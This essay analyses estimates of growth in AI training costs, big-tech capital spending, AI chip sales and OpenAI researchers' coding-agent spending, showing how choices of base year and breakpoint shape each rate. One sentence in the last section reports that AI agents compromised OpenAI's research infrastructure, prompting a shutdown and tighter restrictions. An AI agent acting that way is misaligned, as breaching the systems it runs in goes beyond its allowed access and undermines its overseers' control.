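Google did not sell its chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. They took the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, which came to about $5,000 per chip for each generation. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips removes the least certain costs, but also many of the largest models from a leading developer.

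The growth rate changed little in most of their other tests. It was similar for the top 3, 5 and 20 models. Assuming faster or slower depreciation changed the costs by 10% to 30% on average, but neither this nor different assumptions about when training began changed the growth rate significantly. The exception was a rule that selected the models furthest above the compute trend. It left out many early models and gave a lower growth rate. None of the tests changed the first or last year of the sample.

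### From 2.4x to 3.5x

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5x a year. Over five years, costs would rise about 80-fold at 2.4x a year and about 525-fold at 3.5x. The dashboard does not give the models, period or cost measure behind its figure. However, Epoch AI has also published a list of 59 large models with their estimated costs, from September 2016 to Grok 4 in July 2025. This list makes it possible to change one choice at a time when estimating growth.

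The list's own headline is 2.4x a year. A line through its models up to the end of 2023 does rise 2.4x, and adding the eight later models raises that to 2.7x. The starting date and the type of model have larger effects:

| Models counted | From September 2016 | From January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the list | 2.7x a year (59 models) | 4.6x a year (38 models) |
| Language models, including multimodal ones | 3.3x a year (44 models) | 4.0x a year (33 models) |

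Costs grew 3.9x a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 3.1x to 5.0x, among the 29 language models released since 2020 that were in the top five by compute at release. This group is the closest to the one the dashboard uses for its compute trend, and the interval includes the dashboard's 3.5x. The choice of years and models is therefore enough to explain the gap between 2.4x and 3.5x. The cost measure is probably not the cause, since Cottier and colleagues found almost the same rate with three different measures. The dashboard figure may not come from a fit to costs, because dividing its 5x a year for compute by its 1.49x for chip performance per dollar gives 3.4x.

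Starting the trend line in 2020 does not necessarily give a better estimate, however. That line starts at about $27,000, while a line through the earlier models ends at $100,000, so part of the later line's steepness is recovery from that drop. The typical model released from 2020 onward cost about 24 times as much as the typical earlier model, and the midpoints of the two groups are 3.7 years apart, which brings the rate back to 2.4x a year.

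A year before the Cottier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that training costs grew by about 0.5 OOM, or 3.2x, a year. It combined compute estimates with the price-performance of graphics chips for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The published rates, all from Epoch AI, therefore range from 2.4x to 3.5x a year.

Training costs on the list grew 3.1x a year for the 23 models from January 2020 to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 4.8x a year for the 15 models after that. The difference is only about 0.6 standard errors, and it depends on one model. Without Grok 4, whose training cost Epoch AI estimates at $500 million, growth after ChatGPT's release is 2.1x a year, slower than before. Grok 4 has this much influence because it is the only model on the list from after August 2024.

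Comparing the most expensive flagships avoids some of this scatter. The cost rose 2.9x a year from GPT-3 ($2 million) to GPT-4, and 3.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Growth of 2.4x a year from GPT-4 would have led to a $300 million model by July 2025, and growth of 3.5x to a $730 million one. Grok 4's estimated cost is between the two.

These figures cover only final training runs, which use a minority of developers' research compute. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the hardware cost of the whole development process, including experiments. It rose from $4 million to $90 million, or about 3.0x a year, so in this one comparison, including the rest of development barely changes the growth rate.

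### Capital spending and the base year

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The largest buyers of AI hardware report it every year, so the amounts are far better known than training costs. The table shows four companies' cash spending on property and equipment, in billions of dollars, from their annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June. Because of rounding, totals may differ from the sum of the columns by about $1 billion.

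| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 2016 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 31 |
| 2017 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 40 |
| 2018 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 64 |
| 2019 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 69 |
| 2020 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 93 |
| 2021 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 21 | 125 |
| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 150 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 28 | 140 |
| 2024 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 44 | 217 |
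| 2025 | 91 | 132 | 70 | 65 | 358 |

An article in Tom's Hardware, based on figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, put the four companies' planned 2026 spending at about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion it counted for 2025. That 2025 figure is higher than the $358 billion in the table, probably because it counts Microsoft's spending by calendar year and includes equipment that companies obtained through finance leases. The two totals should not go into one series, but the 77% growth rate can be used to extend the table's series to 2026.

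Average growth to 2025 depends on the year in which the calculation starts:

| Base year | Growth to 2025 | Growth to 2025 without Amazon | Growth to 2026, if plans hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.31x a year | 1.28x | 1.35x |
| 2019 | 1.31x a year | 1.27x | 1.37x |
| 2021 | 1.30x a year | 1.37x | 1.38x |
| 2022 | 1.34x a year | 1.38x | 1.43x |
| 2023 | 1.60x a year | 1.61x | 1.65x |

Annual growth to 2025 is almost the same from four of the five base years. The exception is 2023, when total spending fell by 7% because Amazon and Meta cut back. If spending had instead grown 1.30x that year, as it had on average since 2015, it would have reached $195 billion, and growth from there to 2025 would have been 1.35x a year. Almost all of the difference between 1.34x and 1.60x therefore comes from the choice of base year.

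The choice of breakpoint matters here because ChatGPT was released so close to the dip. Splitting the series at 2022, which ended weeks after the release, gives growth of 1.30x a year before the split and 1.34x after. Splitting it at 2023, which is reasonable because companies needed time to respond, gives 1.25x before and 1.60x after. The later split counts the dip as part of the old trend and the recovery as part of the new one.

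The yearly growth rates give more support to a speed-up. Spending rose 55% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and plans for 2026 imply a 77% rise. The four companies' spending had risen at a similar rate once before, by 60% in 2018, but growth dropped to 8% the next year. Three such rises in a row would be new. However, only two of the three years are complete, and the first started from a low base.

Companies also cannot keep accelerating their spending indefinitely from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined cash capex of these four companies and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to fund further growth with borrowing, new investors or cash reserves.

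### Warehouses and other things in the total

Capex totals include much spending unrelated to AI, such as offices, ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses and delivery vehicles. Amazon's spending rose from $17 billion to $61 billion between 2019 and 2021 as it expanded its delivery network during the pandemic. That rise accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in the four-company total over those two years.

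Spending growth sped up more after ChatGPT's release if Amazon is excluded. With Amazon, growth rose only slightly, from 1.29x a year between 2019 and 2022 to 1.34x a year between 2022 and 2025. Without Amazon, it rose from 1.18x to 1.38x. Amazon's warehouse boom raised growth in the earlier period, which hid much of the speed-up among the other companies. Amazon's own spending growth slowed from 1.56x a year to 1.27x. Excluding Amazon is a crude correction, though, because it is also one of the largest buyers of AI hardware.

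Adding a company can change the growth estimate less. Oracle, which Epoch AI includes in its group, increased its capex almost fivefold between its 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, to $21 billion. Including it raises the group's growth since 2022 only from 1.34x to 1.35x a year, because Oracle is much smaller than the others. All such groups consist of companies that turned out to be large investors, which biases their growth upward. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so their compute grew faster than the world's.

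Growth in total capex can also speed up when growth in AI spending and other spending does not. The four companies do not publish the split, but suppose AI made up 20% of their capex in 2022 and 60% in 2025. AI spending would then have grown 1.9x a year, from $30 billion to $215 billion, and everything else only 1.06x. If both kept growing at those rates, the total would grow faster each year as AI became a larger share of it. Total capex therefore understates the growth of AI spending, and faster growth in the total does not show that AI spending sped up.

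### Chip sales: two figures for one surge

Chip sales are a closer measure of AI spending than capex is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many AI chips the main designers delivered each quarter and converts the counts to Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The estimates count chips that are ready to install, which may take some time to come into use.

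In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7x to 4.1x). In October, it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024. Despite the January wording, both estimates measure growth in quarterly additions. According to the method notes for the January figure, Epoch AI fitted its line to the quantities sold each quarter. The estimates differ because they cover different periods.

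The distinction between stock and flow still matters because the two grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. When the growth of additions slows, the stock keeps growing faster for a while because it started small. In Epoch AI's January data, deliveries in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier, but the cumulative total had grown 3.3x. Growth is slower still over a longer window, with total computing power from Nvidia chips growing 2.3x a year since 2019, according to another Epoch AI chart.

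The January table makes it possible to repeat the fit with different cuts. These are the growth rates for the 14 quarters from April 2022 to September 2025:

| Cut | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9x a year throughout | |
| End of 2022 | 1.6x a year (3 quarters) | 3.8x a year (11 quarters) |
| End of 2023 | 4.4x a year (7 quarters) | 2.7x a year (7 quarters) |

Sales grew slowly in 2022, very fast in 2023, and at a steadier rate since. Splitting the data at the end of 2022 puts the 2023 surge in the later period, so sales appear to speed up after ChatGPT. Splitting it a year later puts the surge in the earlier period, so sales appear to slow down. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The surge looks partly like a one-off rise in the level of sales. It is hard to say how much faster sales have grown since 2023 than before ChatGPT, because the data include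 only three full quarters before its release.

The single line's growth rate also depends on whether it includes the first and last quarters in the table, for which Epoch AI had only partial data. Including them lowers the rate from 3.9x to 3.4x a year. That is close to the published 3.3x, which suggests that Epoch AI included them too. The last quarter causes nearly all of the drop, because its partial data makes sales seem to collapse at the end of 2025.

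The database's coverage also changed partway through the series, with Nvidia included from 2022 and Google from late that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from January 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect on growth minimal because these three made up less than 10% of production at the start of 2024. In its own table, however, they supply about 25% of computing power in the first quarter of that year. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips alone grew 3.6x a year over the 14 quarters, compared with 3.9x for all designers.

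Since better chips give more computing power for the money, sales in dollars grew more slowly than sales in H100 equivalents. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates of chip costs, which leave out servers, networks and buildings:

| Third quarter of | Computing power sold (H100 equivalents) | Growth over the year | Cost of the chips | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | $2.7 billion | |
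| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3x | $9.9 billion | 3.6x |
| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5x | $28.9 billion | 2.9x |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9x | $51.2 billion | 1.8x |

Growth in chip spending halved in two years, although part of the 2024 figure comes from the three added designers. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth in computing power sold sped up slightly, from 2.6x in the year to the third quarter of 2024 to 3.1x in the next, while growth in their chip revenue slowed from 2.5x to 1.7x. The two growth rates can move in opposite directions because performance per dollar improves unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

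Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that some evidence pointed to a further slowdown since 2024, but that this was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no sales of it by the end of its July quarter. A trend line will be too flat if the data end in such a lull, and too steep if they end in the first months of a new chip.

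Later evidence also supports caution about the slowdown. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, had doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100 equivalents. That is more than half of what all chip designers combined sold in the third quarter of 2025. One quarter from one supplier does not establish a trend either, but including it could easily turn a small, insignificant slowdown into a speedup.

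### What can a few weeks of data support?

On 5 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month, "according to breakpoint fits". Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. A month is far shorter than any other doubling time in this field, and at that pace spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

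OpenAI had published the same kind of figures a month earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year and used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

The path between those points was uneven. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from close to zero in February to about $50 by April and $150 by June. It stayed at $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August.

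On those readings, use doubled about every six weeks from April to late August. It hardly grew for much of June and July, then doubled about every two to three weeks after that plateau ended. Placing the breakpoint at the end of the plateau gives the fastest rate, because the line then covers only the climb.

A few weeks of data are not enough to distinguish faster growth from a one-off rise. Willison guessed that the climb began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the climb is a one-off rise from researchers switching to a better tool, and that part should level off once most of them have switched. Daily data do not help much, because 40 daily readings from one company after one product change are not 40 independent observations. The interval from an ordinary fit would therefore be far too narrow.

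The climb may also have started from an unusually low point. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the system that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the system with tighter restrictions. OpenAI does not say whether this reduced researchers' use of coding agents, but any reduction would have made the later rise look steeper.

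Measuring use in dollars adds a further complication because OpenAI valued it at the prices it charges outside customers, not at what the computation costs the company. If researchers moved to a model with a higher price per word, measured spending would rise even if they did no more work with it. Measuring running time avoids this problem. OpenAI reports that its agents' total running time was below its researchers' working time before June and 3.1 times as large by mid-August. That implies running time doubled about every six or seven weeks, which is very fast but slower than monthly doubling.

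The data support a large rise in use within one summer, at one company and from a low base. They are weak evidence of the growth rate even a few months later, since the median researcher's $600 a day would pass $2 million a day within a year if it kept doubling monthly.
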